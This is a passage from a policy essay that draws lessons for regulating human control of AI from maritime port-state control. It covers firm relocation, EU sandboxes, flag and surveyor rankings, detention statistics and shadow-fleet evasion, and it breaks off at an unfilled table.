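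There is better evidence that firms hold products back. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, who model AI regulation as a game between governments and companies, point out that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. Google and Meta had earlier pulled out of China rather than comply with its censorship laws. These firms gave up or postponed sales, and the strict state's rules still protected the people inside it. Those people also had to do without the product, a real drawback that may be the one legislators hear about most.

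According to the United Nations University essay mentioned earlier, large firms can afford lawyers and compliance staff for dozens of legal systems, but many startups can't. If so, the companies that threaten most loudly to leave may be the best able to comply, while small firms may quietly stay out of the market.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues against countries loosening their safety rules to stay ahead of rivals. He argues that any lead would be short because AI capabilities spread quickly. According to figures he cites, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He also argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty. Weaker oversight, in his view, leaves every country more exposed to misuse and to systems that nobody can control.

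This is a strong reply to a government that wants to win a race, but only a partial reply to the fear that firms will relocate. Rapid spread means that a state gains little by luring developers with lax rules, but also that more states have the skills to host them, which makes moving easier. Abiri's evidence on costs is more useful. He cites a 2017 review of research in which Dechezleprêtre and Sato concluded that environmental regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness. Factories are harder to move than software, so the finding may not carry over fully. Still, people also predicted that pollution rules would drive firms abroad, and most of that relocation did not happen.

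### Choosing a regulator inside the EU

Firms that accept the EU's rules still have some choice over which national authority applies them. The AI Act requires member states to provide regulatory sandboxes, where firms can test AI systems under supervision before putting them on the market. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, warns that national differences could lead to "sandbox arbitrage", with developers picking the country whose authority interprets the Act most leniently.

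Unlike the sandbox in Delaware's draft, European sandboxes cannot relax the law, and taking part in one does not create a presumption that a developer's system complies. Ahern thinks some developers may find them unattractive for these reasons.

Developers still have reason to choose between national sandboxes. A developer that follows the sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is safe from administrative fines under the Act, and authorities elsewhere in the Union have to take its exit report "positively into account". Suppose one national authority accepts that a single person can effectively oversee 500 automated hiring decisions an hour, while others think 50 is the limit. Developers would have good reason to apply to the first, and could then use its report when selling in the other 26 countries. Common guidance on such questions would remove most of this advantage, and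 Ahern wants the European Commission and the AI Board, where the member states coordinate, to provide it.

Privacy law shows what can happen when a company's location determines its regulator. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment normally leads cross-border cases against it. Many large American technology firms have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish regulator leads many of the biggest cases. Lancieri and colleagues argue that the firms captured the regulator and blocked enforcement.

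That overstates the record as a whole. In May 2023 the Irish authority fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States. But it had not wanted to impose a fine, and did so only because the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, overruled it. Low Irish taxes also make it hard to tell how many firms came to Ireland because of its regulator. The case is still a useful model for drafters. If one state leads the supervision of a company that operates in many, the others need a way to overrule it, and a deadline for doing so would help.

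### When leaving pays

Lancieri and colleagues write that a firm can comply with a rule, evade it or withdraw from the market. Their reasoning supports the conclusion that a firm leaves only if it would save more on oversight than it would lose in profit on sales in that market, plus any cost of moving. That profit should be counted before subtracting the cost of oversight.

The figures below are invented and are in millions of euros a year. Both firms are based in a state with strict rules and spend 3 million on human oversight. Firm A sells there, while Firm B sells only in other countries.

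| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Sales in the strict market | 40 | 0 |
| Profit on those sales before oversight | 12 | 0 |
| Oversight cost saved by leaving | 3 | 3 |
| Yearly cost of the move | 1 | 1 |
| Result of leaving | Loses 10 | Gains 2 |

Firm A stays, because leaving would pay only if oversight cost more than 13 million, about a third of its sales in the strict market. Firm B leaves only if the rule applies to firms based in the state. If the rule instead covers systems sold or used there, it doesn't apply to Firm B, which has no local customers and so no reason to move. A human-control rule tied to a firm's location therefore tends to drive out firms without local customers.

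Uber's test cars in 2016 were close to Firm B. California's testing permit did not allow paid rides, so Uber lost little revenue by sending the cars to Arizona. Waymo's robotaxis in California are like Firm A, because if rides are roughly proportional to cars, Waymo would lose more than half the fleet's business by leaving the state.

The calculation changes if a firm can move only its supervisors. Suppose Firm A could hire them abroad for 2 million a year instead of 3 million. It would save 1 million a year without losing any sales. Even a small difference in wages would justify the move once the savings had covered the cost of setting up the office. This kind of relocation will probably be common wherever the rules allow it.

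Market size also affects whether a firm stays. If Firm A sold only a tenth as much in the strict state, its profit there before oversight would be 1.2 million. If oversight still cost 3 million, because the firm needs the same control room for fewer customers, it would do better to withdraw. A small country that acts alone is more likely to lose suppliers than the EU is, and has more to gain from adopting the same rule as its neighbours.

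A firm may also try to sell into the strict market without paying for the required oversight. A foreign company with the same sales and costs as Firm A would save 3 million a year this way. If the authorities caught it, it would lose 12 million in profit and pay a fine of 10 million, so breaking the rule is profitable as long as the yearly chance of being caught is below about 14% (3 divided by 22). If the company has no assets that the state can seize, it can ignore the fine and risks only the 12 million. Breaking the rule is then profitable up to a 25% chance of being caught, so the authorities have to be nearly twice as likely to catch the company to deter it.

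## How port-state control checks foreign ships

Under port-state control, officials board foreign ships in harbour, check them against international rules, and can hold a ship until its owner has repaired it. The country has leverage over the owner because the ship is in its port, whereas a foreign company with no assets in the country can ignore its fines. In a press release, the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU, 2026), the group of maritime authorities that coordinates inspections in Europe and Canada, describes port-state control as a way to enforce the rules where "the owner and flag State have failed in their responsibility".

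### Why ports took up the task

In March 1978 the Liberian-flagged tanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 220,000 tons of crude oil. *History • Mission*, a page by the German flag administration Deutsche Flagge, attributes the accident to a steering-gear breakdown, poor monitoring of the ship's technical condition, an inadequately trained crew and weak safety management on board. The oil reached French beaches, although Liberia, as the flag state, had the main duty to prevent such failings.

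Several European authorities had agreed to check working conditions on visiting ships, and their agreement was about to take effect when the tanker ran aground. Public outcry pushed governments to go further. In January 1982, fourteen European countries signed the Paris Memorandum, which covered safety and pollution as well as working conditions, according to the Paris MoU. Inspections under it began on 1 July.

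The Paris Memorandum was set up quickly, partly because it is an agreement between maritime authorities rather than a treaty that parliaments had to ratify, as the failed 1986 convention on ship registration was. According to Paris MoU's *The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control*, it now has 27 active members, with Russia suspended, and its members adopted a 46th amendment in May 2025. Eight other regional groups have copied the model, and the US Coast Guard runs its own inspections.

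A state's power to inspect foreign ships comes from its sovereignty over its ports, not from the memorandum. The main shipping treaties also give port officials a specific right of control. Under the safety convention, an inspector must accept a ship's valid certificates unless there are clear grounds to believe that the ship doesn't match them. If the ship doesn't match, the inspector must keep it from sailing until it can do so safely. Directive 2009/16/EC also makes inspection a legal duty in the EU, as the Swedish Transport Agency's *Port state control* explains.

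Inspectors enforce rules that states have already agreed on by treaty, even against ships whose flag state never joined the treaty. The Asia-Pacific group, the Tokyo MOU, bases its inspections on 15 treaties and protocols, which do not include the IMO's voluntary code for autonomous ships. Until the mandatory version takes effect, a port that wants to enforce the code's human-control rules will have to make them a condition of entry under its own law.

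### From risk profile to inspection

Inspectors can't board every ship, so they start with a database that rates each ship as high, standard or low risk. The rating is based on the ship's type and age, the records of its flag, its recognised organisation and the company that operates it, and its own deficiencies and detentions over the past three years. A high-risk ship becomes due for inspection after about six months, a standard-risk ship after about a year, and a low-risk ship after up to three years.

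When a ship is due for inspection, it becomes "Priority I", and Paris members promise to inspect every Priority I ship that calls at their ports. Each member must also meet a yearly inspection commitment. Tokyo members choose ships to inspect in a similar way. According to Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*, high-risk ships accounted for 41% of inspections that year and low-risk ships for 13%.

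The present system replaced a cruder routine in which European ports inspected ships about every six months. Between 2008 and 2017, a period that includes the switch, yearly inspections fell from roughly 24,000 to 18,000, while the number of individual ships inspected stayed at about 15,000, according to the Dutch magazine SWZ Maritime. Ports inspected low-risk ships less often, which gave owners a reason to want a low-risk profile.

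On board, the inspector first checks the certificates and looks over the ship. A more detailed inspection follows if there are clear grounds for one. Examples in Maritime Cyprus' *Loss Prevention* (2025) include evidence that the ship, its equipment or its crew fall substantially short of the rules, or that the master or crew don't know essential safety procedures. A ship with valid certificates can therefore still face a more detailed inspection if its crew can't launch a lifeboat.

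### Deficiency, detention and ban

The inspector records each failing as a deficiency and sets a deadline for fixing it. Some repairs must happen before departure, while others can wait for the next port. In 2025 Paris MoU inspectors found deficiencies in 9,879 of 16,474 inspections, according to the group's annual report, *Port State Control*. They recorded 51,797 deficiencies, of which 4,744, or about one in eleven, were serious enough to justify detention. Fire safety was the largest category, with 17%.

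Few of the deficiencies in these figures concern human control. The watchkeeping chapter of the training convention's code, which covers who must be on duty and fit for it, accounted for 733 deficiencies, or 1.4%. Crews may be following those rules well, but watchkeeping is also hard to inspect. An inspector in port can see a broken fire door but has to rely on logs and interviews to judge whether the officer on the bridge was awake at three o'clock the previous morning.

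The counts also depend on what inspectors look for. In autumn 2025 the Paris and Tokyo groups ran a joint campaign on ballast water, which can carry organisms from one sea to another. Ballast-water deficiencies in the Paris region rose from 965 in 2024 to 1,591 in 2025, and in the Tokyo region they tripled. Much of the rise was probably due to closer inspection rather than worse handling of ballast water. A similar campaign in 2024 examined wages and employment contracts, and Paris inspectors detained 30 of 3,863 ships over them.

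Detention is the main sanction. A detained ship may not leave until it can sail without endangering the people on board or threatening unreasonable harm to the sea. If the port can't handle the repairs, the authorities may let the ship sail to a named repair yard. The owner pays for the work and loses the ship's earnings in the meantime. Ships lost an average of 5.6 days per detention in 2025, according to *The Inspection Iceberg* by RightShip, a company that sells information on ship risk.

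Owners have some protection against overzealous inspectors. The safety convention entitles them to compensation for undue delay, and the Tokyo MOU has a panel that reviews disputed detentions. These protections help little when the dispute is political. Detentions of Panamanian ships in China jumped in 2026 during the two countries' quarrel over the canal ports, as The Maritime Executive's *Panama Ship Registry Returns to Paris MoU “White List”* reported. China denied retaliating and said the ships had been involved in accidents with fishing boats. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the detentions were retaliation, because inspectors who want to find a fault on an ageing cargo ship can usually find one.

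The last step is a ban, which the Paris group calls refusal of access. The usual reason is repeated detention. Under the 2009 EU directive, a ship is banned after a third detention within 36 months if its flag is on the Black List (explained below), or within 24 months if its flag is on the Grey List. A first ban lasts at least three months and a second at least a year. Ships are also banned for sailing while under detention or for failing to go to the repair yard.

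From 2023 to 2025, Paris members issued 45 bans, 33 of them for multiple detentions and 11 for failing to call at the repair yard. Ships flying Panama's flag received the most, with seven bans in 5,731 inspections, while ships flying Cameroon's flag received six in only 138.

### What the authorities publish

The Paris group publishes every inspection result, listed by ship, and lets anyone download the whole dataset. Charterers, insurers and banks can therefore check a ship's record before dealing with its owner. Publication costs the authorities very little, and it lets private firms penalize the owners of ships with poor records without a further order from a port.

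The Tokyo MOU also publishes a monthly list of ships that inspectors have detained three or more times in the past twelve months. Since January 2026 it has published quarterly lists of the best and worst companies. Company lists may be more useful than flag lists, since an owner can change a ship's flag more easily than the company that operates it.

### The formula for ranking flags

The best-known publication is the Paris group's White, Grey and Black List, which ranks flags by how often inspectors detain their ships. The list covers three years and includes only flags with at least 30 inspections in that time.

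A simple ranking by detention rate would be unfair to small flags. Three detentions in 30 inspections could be bad luck, while 300 in 3,000 could not. The formula in Paris MoU's *Explanatory note* (2026) therefore leaves a margin for chance around a yardstick of 7%, which the group's committee chose. If N is the number of inspections over three years, the limits are:

Black List limit = 0.07N + (0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93))

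White List limit = 0.07N − (0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93))

A flag with more detentions than the upper limit goes on the Black List, and one with fewer than the lower limit goes on the White List. Flags in between go on the Grey List.

The first term, 0.07N, is the number of detentions a flag would have if inspectors detained 7% of its ships. The square root is the standard deviation, or how far the number would typically stray from that by chance. The factor 1.645 sets the confidence level at 95%, so a flag with a true rate of 7% would end up on the Black List by chance about one time in 20. The 0.5 is a small correction because detentions come in whole numbers.

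For example, Panama-flagged ships were inspected 5,731 times from 2023 to 2025. Seven per cent of that is 401.2. The standard deviation is 19.3, which gives a margin of 0.5 + 1.645 × 19.3, or about 32.3. Subtracting the margin gives a White List limit of 369, and adding it gives a Black List limit of 433. Panama had 338 detentions, so it is on the White List.

Inspectors checked Cameroon's ships 138 times and detained them 44 times. Cameroon's Black List limit for that many inspections is 15 detentions, which is 7 per cent of 138 (9.7) plus a margin of 5.4, rounded to a whole number.

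The margin is less than a tenth of Panama's expected detentions but more than half of Cameroon's, so it matters much more for Cameroon. The margin also explains why Tunisia, with five detentions in 31 inspections, is on the Grey List with a detention rate of 16%, while Belize is on the Black List with 13.5%. Tunisia has had too few inspections for anyone to be confident that its ships are bad.

The group ranks flags within a list by moving the yardstick in steps of three percentage points and repeating the calculation. Each step counts as one point of "excess factor". Cameroon's factor is 7.14, so its record would still have been too bad with a yardstick of 25%. The group rates any Black List flag with a factor above 4 as very high risk.

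### Open registries at both ends of the list

The table shows results for ten flags from 2023 to 2025. The Asia-Pacific figures come from Tokyo MOU's *Flag Performance List*, which uses the categories high, medium and low performance.

| Flag | Paris inspections | Paris detentions | Paris rate | Paris list | Tokyo rate | Tokyo list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahamas | 1,604 | 40 | 2.5% | White | 2.6% | High |
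| Malta | 3,637 | 101 | 2.8% | White | 3.0% | High |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White | 2.7% | High |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White | 3.5% | High |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White | 4.5% | High |
| Palau | 517 | 60 | 11.6% | Black | 16.7% | Low |
| Togo | 213 | 28 | 13.1% | Black | 21.0% | Low |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black | 14.5% | Low |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black | 20.4% | Low |
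| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black | 23.9% | Low |

All ten accept foreign-owned ships, so being open does not by itself make a registry unsafe. Inspectors detained ships registered in the Bahamas slightly less often than British ones (2.7%) and about a twelfth as often as those registered in Cameroon. The two regions have different inspectors and largely different traffic, but they sort these flags the same way.

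Nearly all the flags on the Paris Black List sell registration to foreigners, with Viet Nam the main exception. Strict national registers such as Norway and Denmark have detention rates of 1.3%, well below that of any big open registry. An owner who wants to run a substandard ship will probably look for an open registry, but most ships in open registries belong to owners who don't want to run one. Alderton and Winchester found a similar split between established and newer registers in accident records from the 1990s.

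Differences between flags' detention rates partly reflect factors other than the flag itself. General cargo ships made up a quarter of Paris inspections in 2025 but 41% of detentions, while container ships had a detention rate of only 2%. A flag with many old general cargo ships will therefore do badly even if its staff are conscientious. *Evidence on target factors used for port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2009) found that the ship's age accounted for 40% of the contribution to detention, its recognised organisation for 31% and the place of inspection for 17%, which leaves little for everything else, including the flag. But a flag state decides which old ships and which surveyors to accept, so the first two figures may include some of its influence.

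A flag can also be on the White List with a worse-than-average detention rate. To qualify, its rate must be clearly below 7%, but the average over the three years was only about 4%. Panama and Liberia are both on the list with rates worse than average. Panama had spent several years on the Grey List before July 2026, and about 30 more detentions would have kept it there. Its rate was lower, at 5.2%, in the 2017–2019 list reproduced by DGRM, the Portuguese maritime authority.

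A ship can qualify as low-risk only if its flag is on the White List and the flag state has undergone an IMO audit. Owners under such a flag therefore face fewer inspections, and each bad ship that the flag state keeps on its register puts this benefit at risk for all of them.

The Paris group will replace the formula on 6 July 2027. Paris MoU's *Information on new RO performance calculation* describes a simpler test for recognised organisations, consistent with the one for flags. A detention rate below the overall average counts as high performance, a rate of at least twice the average as low, and anything in between as medium. If the group had applied this test to flags for 2023 to 2025, Panama and Liberia would have dropped to medium, while the Marshall Islands, Malta and the Bahamas would have stayed in the top category. The Tokyo MOU will introduce matching methods in January 2028.

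Rating flag states against an average is stricter than using a fixed standard when most ships are improving, because each flag state has to keep up with the others. It is more lenient when most ships are getting worse. A drafter who copies the new test for human control of AI should therefore keep a fixed minimum as well, or a general decline in supervision would leave everyone's rating unchanged.

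### Ranking the surveyors

The private surveyors that certify ships for flag states, called recognised organisations, have their own ranking. They carry out most of the surveys that the law requires of flag states, according to MarineLink's coverage of the 2011–2013 results. If a surveyor passes a ship it should have failed, the flag state may not know until a foreign port finds the defect.

The Paris group uses the same formula to rate surveyors, with a yardstick of 2% and a minimum of 60 inspections. It counts only detentions in which the inspector holds the surveyor responsible for a serious defect. The gap between surveyors is even wider than the gap between flags.

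| Recognised organisation | Inspections 2023–2025 | Detentions it was responsible for | Rate | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Bureau of Shipping | 6,270 | 5 | 0.1% | High |
| DNV | 18,350 | 26 | 0.1% | High |
| Lloyd's Register | 11,729 | 25 | 0.2% | High |
| Phoenix Register of Shipping | 700 | 8 | 1.1% | Medium |
| Bulgarian Register of Shipping | 273 | 11 | 4.0% | Low |
| Hellas Naval Bureau of Shipping | 106 | 6 | 5.7% | Low |
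| Others, taken together | 342 | 35 | 10.2% | Low |

The big classification societies work for both open and national registers, which helps explain why Liberia and the Marshall Islands do well. The worst results come from the "others", a residual group so varied that a flag state can't tell from its results which surveyor to drop.

Inspectors currently have to judge whether a defect was the surveyor's fault, and different inspectors may judge differently. From 2027 the group will instead attribute each serious defect to whichever organisation issued or endorsed the certificate for that part of the ship. Inspectors will no longer have to decide who was at fault, but a surveyor may get a bad mark for something that broke after the survey.

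The ranking partly offsets the conflict of interest in having owners pay their own surveyors. Ships certified by a lax surveyor get a worse risk profile and face more inspections, so owners of good ships have a reason to use another surveyor. AI auditors paid by the firms they audit will have the same conflict. A regulator could rank them the same way, but only if someone else later checks the systems they passed.

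### Detentions since the pandemic

Inspectors under the Paris Memorandum detained ships 688 times in 2025, in 4.18% of inspections, and issued 19 bans. The detention rate was 2.99% in 2019, the last year before the pandemic. Rates in the Asia-Pacific region are also higher than in 2019, but they have been falling since 2023.

| | Paris MoU | Tokyo MOU |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections in 2025 | 16,474 | 35,546 |
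| Detentions in 2025 | 688 | 1,255 |
| Detention rate in 2019 | 2.99% | 3.13% |
| Highest rate since 2019 | 4.3% (2022) | 4.3% (2023) |
| Detention rate in 2025 | 4.18% | 3.53% |

Comparing with 2019 makes the European rise look steeper because 2019 was an unusually good year. The rate was about 3.9% in both 2016 and 2017. The 19 bans were the most since the pandemic began, but Paris members issued more in every year from 2016 to 2019.

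The Paris group warns that the figures may point to falling standards. It found no single area of the rules behind the increase, but the detention rate for bulk carriers, which carry loose cargo such as grain and ore, rose from 3.6% in 2023 to 5.4% in 2025. If it had stayed at 3.6%, there would have been about 65 fewer detentions in 2025, and the overall rate would have been 3.8%, slightly lower than in 2023. The rise among bulk carriers therefore accounts for the whole increase in the overall rate over those two years, but not for the larger increase after 2019.

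Tokyo MOU members inspected 19,980 individual ships in 2025, about two thirds of the 30,046 that visited the region. That coverage is very high for an inspection system, and no AI regulator could come close to it by sending inspectors to firms. It is possible because ships keep returning to a limited number of ports, where officials are already stationed.

### Whether inspections make ships safer

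The most direct evidence comes from ships that inspectors visited more than once. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008), in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, used 4,080 records from the Swedish Maritime Administration for 1996 to 2001. For 874 repeat inspections, they used a statistical model for counts to compare each ship's deficiencies with those at its previous inspection. The number of deficiencies fell by 63%.

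Inspections very likely have some effect, because inspectors order owners to fix what they find. But 63% is probably too high. Some ships do unusually badly at the first inspection and would have done better at the next one anyway. Owners who expected to fail again may have kept their ships out of Swedish ports, which would leave the better ships in the sample. The figure also measures the deficiencies inspectors record rather than the accidents the system is meant to prevent.

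Evidence on accidents is more mixed. Knapp and Franses (2006), in *Analysis of the Maritime Inspection Regimes*, found that frequently inspected ships did not necessarily have fewer accidents and could have more. Inspectors visit risky ships more often, so those ships would have more accidents even if every inspection made them safer.

To deal with this problem, later researchers used duration models, which estimate how a ship's risk of an accident changes over time and with its history, including past inspections. One analysis covered more than 50,000 ships from 1978 to 2007 and accounted for changes in each ship's characteristics and in the shipping economy. The effect of inspections differed by type of ship, and the results suggested that some ships get more inspections than they need.

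In another set of estimates, a port inspection saved an average of $74,000 to $192,000, depending on the model, by lowering the risk of losing the ship entirely. The median saving was only $19,000 to $46,000, so a minority of ships account for much of the benefit. The gains were generally greater for old and large ships. An inspection costs little by comparison, so the estimates support inspecting ships and, even more, choosing carefully which ones to inspect.

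Ports may not yet be choosing the right ships to inspect. The risk profile draws heavily on detentions, but a ship likely to be detained isn't always likely to have an accident. Heij and Knapp (2018), in *Shipping Inspections, Detentions, and Accidents*, tested a selection method that used both risks. It found 30 to 50% more of the ships that later had accidents than a method using detentions alone, depending on how many ships the ports inspected. A regulator of human control could make the same mistake if it targeted firms with missing paperwork and overlooked dangerous firms whose paperwork is excellent but whose supervisors never intervene.

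According to World Ports' *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*, the Tokyo MOU regards a falling casualty rate, and its strong correlation with detentions, as proof that inspections have helped to eliminate substandard ships. But newer fleets, better navigation equipment and pressure from insurers could all produce the same correlation, because better ships would have fewer casualties and fewer detentions.

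### Inspected ships are not a random sample

The detention rates above cover only the ships that inspectors chose to board. *From Black-Grey-White Detention-based Lists of Flags* (Degré, 2008) points out that the Paris group uses a flag's place on the Black List as one reason to inspect its ships. Each list therefore influences the data used to compile the next one.

The way inspectors choose ships can change a flag's detention rate even when its fleet stays the same. Suppose a flag has 1,000 ships, 100 of them unsafe, and inspectors detain every unsafe ship they board. If they choose 200 ships at random, they will detain about 20, a rate of 10%. If they instead use risk profiles that make an unsafe ship three times as likely to be chosen as a safe one, about a quarter of the 200 will be unsafe, and the detention rate will be about 25%.

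Better targeting can therefore raise the detention rate even when ships are not getting worse, which is another reason to treat the rise since 2019 with caution. It can also distort comparisons between flags, but the list still has value. If a flag's ships were all sound, boarding them more often would produce more clean inspections and a lower rate. Targeting alone is also unlikely to explain a gap as wide as that between the Bahamas and Cameroon. It is a more serious problem when comparing flags with similar rates, such as Liberia and the Marshall Islands, and for ships missing from the data because their owners avoid the ports.

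A new inspection system could reduce the problem by choosing a small share of its targets at random. If 5% of the 16,474 Paris inspections in 2025 had been random, inspectors could have used those roughly 820 ships to estimate the condition of all the ships that call at their ports. That sample would be too small to rank most flags but large enough to show whether ships as a whole are getting better or worse. Inspectors would waste some visits on good ships and might miss a few bad ones.

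## How ships evade port inspections and how it is detected

Inspectors can board only ships that come into port, and an owner who expects a ship to fail inspection can disguise it or keep it away. The best-documented cases involve the shadow fleet, a group of mostly old tankers that operate with hidden ownership and doubtful registration or insurance, often to move sanctioned oil. Their owners mainly want to evade sanctions rather than safety rules, but the same methods also let the ships avoid inspection.

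### A new flag after a detention

The Paris group rates a ship partly by its flag and its recognised organisation, so an owner may be able to improve a bad rating by replacing them. Cariou and Wolff (2011), in *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?*, looked for this in six years of inspection data on 7,500 vessels. They used a bivariate probit model to jointly estimate the chances that a ship would change its flag and that it would change its classification society. Ships were more likely to make these changes if they were in relatively bad condition or had made them before.

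This is consistent with owners shopping for a better rating, but some of the ships may have moved because a careful register or surveyor expelled them. Either way, a recent change is a warning sign for an inspector.

The main safeguard against ships shedding their records is the IMO number, which a ship receives at construction and keeps for life. Global Financial Integrity describes the bulk carrier *Pan Jasmine*, which had to leave American waters in 2021 after inspectors in New Orleans found wood-boring insects in its packing timber. Within months it had a new flag and a new name, *Ethra Gold*, which the organisation says effectively erased its record. A ship's record should survive such changes where inspectors search by IMO number, because the Paris risk profile counts the ship's own detentions whatever flag it flies. An AI regulator would need an equally permanent identifier for each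 system or operator.

Ships on sanctions lists now change flags much faster than they used to. Lloyd's List's *Flag hopping hits unprecedented levels among sanctioned fleet* (2025) put the average time from sanction to first flag change at 267 days for ships sanctioned in 2018, 85 days for 2024 and 45 days for 2025. The 2025 figure is too low, because the analysis dates from early that year and could count only ships that had already changed flag. A fairer comparison is the share of all sanctioned ships that changed flag within about three months, which rose from 6% (12 of 211) in 2018 to 45% (about 145 of 323) in 2024.

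Registries have tried to slow this down by sharing information on problem ships. Their database, the Registry Information Sharing Compact, had only 13 members in 2025, according to *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform*, a paper from the British defence and security think tank RUSI. A ship that a member rejects can apply to a registry outside the group.

### Regions that inspect less

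An owner can also keep the same flag and move the ship to another region. The Paris MoU worried about this while preparing its risk-based system, and hoped other regions would adopt a similar one so that substandard ships could not find work there.

Two studies of the Indian Ocean region suggest different answers to how much an owner gains by choosing the right port. Cariou and colleagues analysed 26,515 inspections from 2002 to 2006 and concluded that detention rates differed between countries essentially because different ships called there, not because officials inspected differently. Cariou and Wolff (2010) analysed 42,071 inspections in 14 countries in *La détention des navires par les Etats du Port* and found significant differences between countries after allowing for the ships' characteristics. Both could be right if differences between ships explain most of the gap and differences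 between officials explain a smaller part, which is easier to detect in a larger sample.

A ship that disappears from one region's records after a detention and appears in another's may be evading inspection. A long gap between inspections is weaker evidence by itself. TradeWinds reported that more than 70% of the vessels in serious incidents in 2020 or 2021 had no port-state inspection that year, but some were probably low-risk ships that weren't due for one, and the pandemic had reduced the number of inspections.

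Regional groups shared information better in 2025, according to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025*. But shared data help only where officials act on them, and the Paris MoU has had no working partner in Russia's ports since it suspended the country in May 2022.

### Flags that no state granted

Some ships practice evasion by flying a false flag, which is a state's flag used without that state's knowledge or authority. The Democratic Republic of the Congo first raised the problem at the IMO in 2017, when it reported about 73 ships using its flag fraudulently, according to the IMO's *Legal Committee work on fraudulent registration of ships*. *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the IMO had identified 587 falsely flagged ships by November 2026 and that nearly 40 states had reported misuse of their flags.

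Some false flags are easy to spot. Malawi has no ship register, yet The Maritime Executive reported that 24 sanctioned vessels had claimed its flag while carrying Russian oil. Other ships carry papers from fake registers, whose websites pose as those of national maritime administrations. The lack of a classification society is another warning sign. Marine Insight's *IMO Identifies 529 False-Flagged Ships Ahead Of Key Legal Sub-Committee Meeting* reported that 356 of the 529 ships on the IMO's list in spring 2026 had none. A ship's radio signal can't confirm its flag, because the signal's identity number shows only which flag the ship claims, so the inspector has to ask the state itself.

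A false flag also voids the ship's insurance, according to an expert quoted in GTR's *Russian vessels using false flags to transport billions worth of sanctioned oil*. FleetLeaks' *Shadow Tankers Rise* (2026) describes the wreck of the uninsured *Caroline Bezengi*, a tanker built in 2001 that ran aground off Oman with 800,000 barrels of Russian crude. Its registered owner had already dissolved, its flag state had suspended its registry for fraud, and no insurer came forward to pay for a clean-up estimated at $200–500 million.

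### Why the counts disagree

Published counts of these ships range from a few dozen to nearly 2,000. FleetLeaks' *Maritime Risk Soars* (2026) gives figures from two ship-tracking companies, Kpler and Windward. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air's *Russian flag refuge* (2026) covers only ships in Russia's trade. For the shadow fleet as a whole, Brunila's *Flags of Deceit* (2026) cites a high estimate by Windward, and EU Insider's *Europe Agrees to Board More Shadow-Fleet Tankers* gives the latest totals from the sanctions lists.

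| What the count covers | Ships | Date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely flagged ships in any trade (IMO) | 587 | November 2026 | Schuler |
| Ships at risk of using false flags (Kpler) | 354 | October 2026 | FleetLeaks |
| Iran-linked ships with fake identities (Windward) | 278 | August–November 2026 | FleetLeaks |
| Falsely flagged ships in Russia's shadow fleet | 45 | June 2026 | CREA |
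| Shadow fleet, high estimate (Windward) | 1,942 | 2025 | Brunila |
| Shadow tankers worldwide | About 1,000 | September 2026 | FleetLeaks |
| Shadow-fleet ships under EU sanctions | 677 | December 2026 | EU Insider |
| Shadow-fleet ships under UK sanctions | 655 | December 2026 | EU Insider |

The IMO's database marks a ship as falsely flagged once a state confirms that the ship isn't legally on its register, and the mark stays until the ship registers somewhere else. The total therefore rises when more states check, and it misses ships whose supposed flag state hasn't replied. Kpler's figure includes suspected cases as well as proven ones. These differences explain how the IMO's total could rise by 11% between April and November 2026 even though CREA's count for Russia's fleet had fallen from 101 in October 2025 to 45 in June 2026.

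The shadow fleet is harder to count because it has no agreed definition. Estimates depend on which behaviour an analyst treats as suspicious and whose oil the ships carry. A sanctions list includes only the ships a government has chosen to name.

### Ships that pass without calling

A tanker can load in a Russian Baltic port, sail through the Danish straits and the English Channel, and unload in India without entering a European harbour. The Paris MoU warns that ships in transit may be substandard and "fall outside our regular risk-based port State control system". Coastal states have little power to stop a properly registered ship that is only passing through.

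Coastal states can still question passing ships. Britain asks suspicious tankers in the Channel for proof of insurance, though they don't have to answer. By July 2025 it had challenged 343 ships, about 40 a month. RUSI judges that the checks work on ships that depend on access to European ports, but others can refuse or take another route. In August 2025 the *Blue*, a sanctioned tanker carrying Russian crude to India, appeared off Ireland under a false Benin flag, apparently to avoid the Channel.

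A refusal to answer or a long detour is a warning sign, but an answer doesn't prove that a ship is insured, because sham insurers sell worthless certificates. The EU introduced a mandatory reporting system for ships in April 2025. At a meeting in Paris on 4 December 2026, some countries were still considering an insurance reporting mechanism for ships in their territorial waters, according to EconoTimes' *UK and France Back More Sanctions Work Against Russia’s Shadow Fleet* (2026).

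### Where the Comoros fleet went

In 2025 the Comoros, an island state off East Africa, became one of the main destinations for tankers that Gabon, Barbados, the Cook Islands and Panama had expelled from their registers. According to Windward data published by Sea and Job that summer, the Comoros flagged 38% of sanctioned shadow-fleet tonnage, excluding small and falsely flagged ships.

Intershipping Services, a private company based in the United Arab Emirates, ran the registers of both the Comoros and Gabon. The EU and the UK sanctioned the company in July 2025, and the number of shadow ships on the Comoros register fell sharply within months. Some tankers then flew the Comoros flag falsely. By June 2026, 41 of the sanctioned ships on the register at its peak were flying the Russian flag, according to CREA. Gambia removed 71 tankers from its register in November 2025, as Infomarine reported,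 and 31 ships from its peak fleet also later flew the Russian flag.

Brunila mapped flag changes among 797 sanctioned ships, using a database of sanctions records from February 2026. In the figures below, each ship counts as one move, which is split into fractions if the ship had several past or current flags.

| Flag | Ships received | Ships lost |
|---|---|---|
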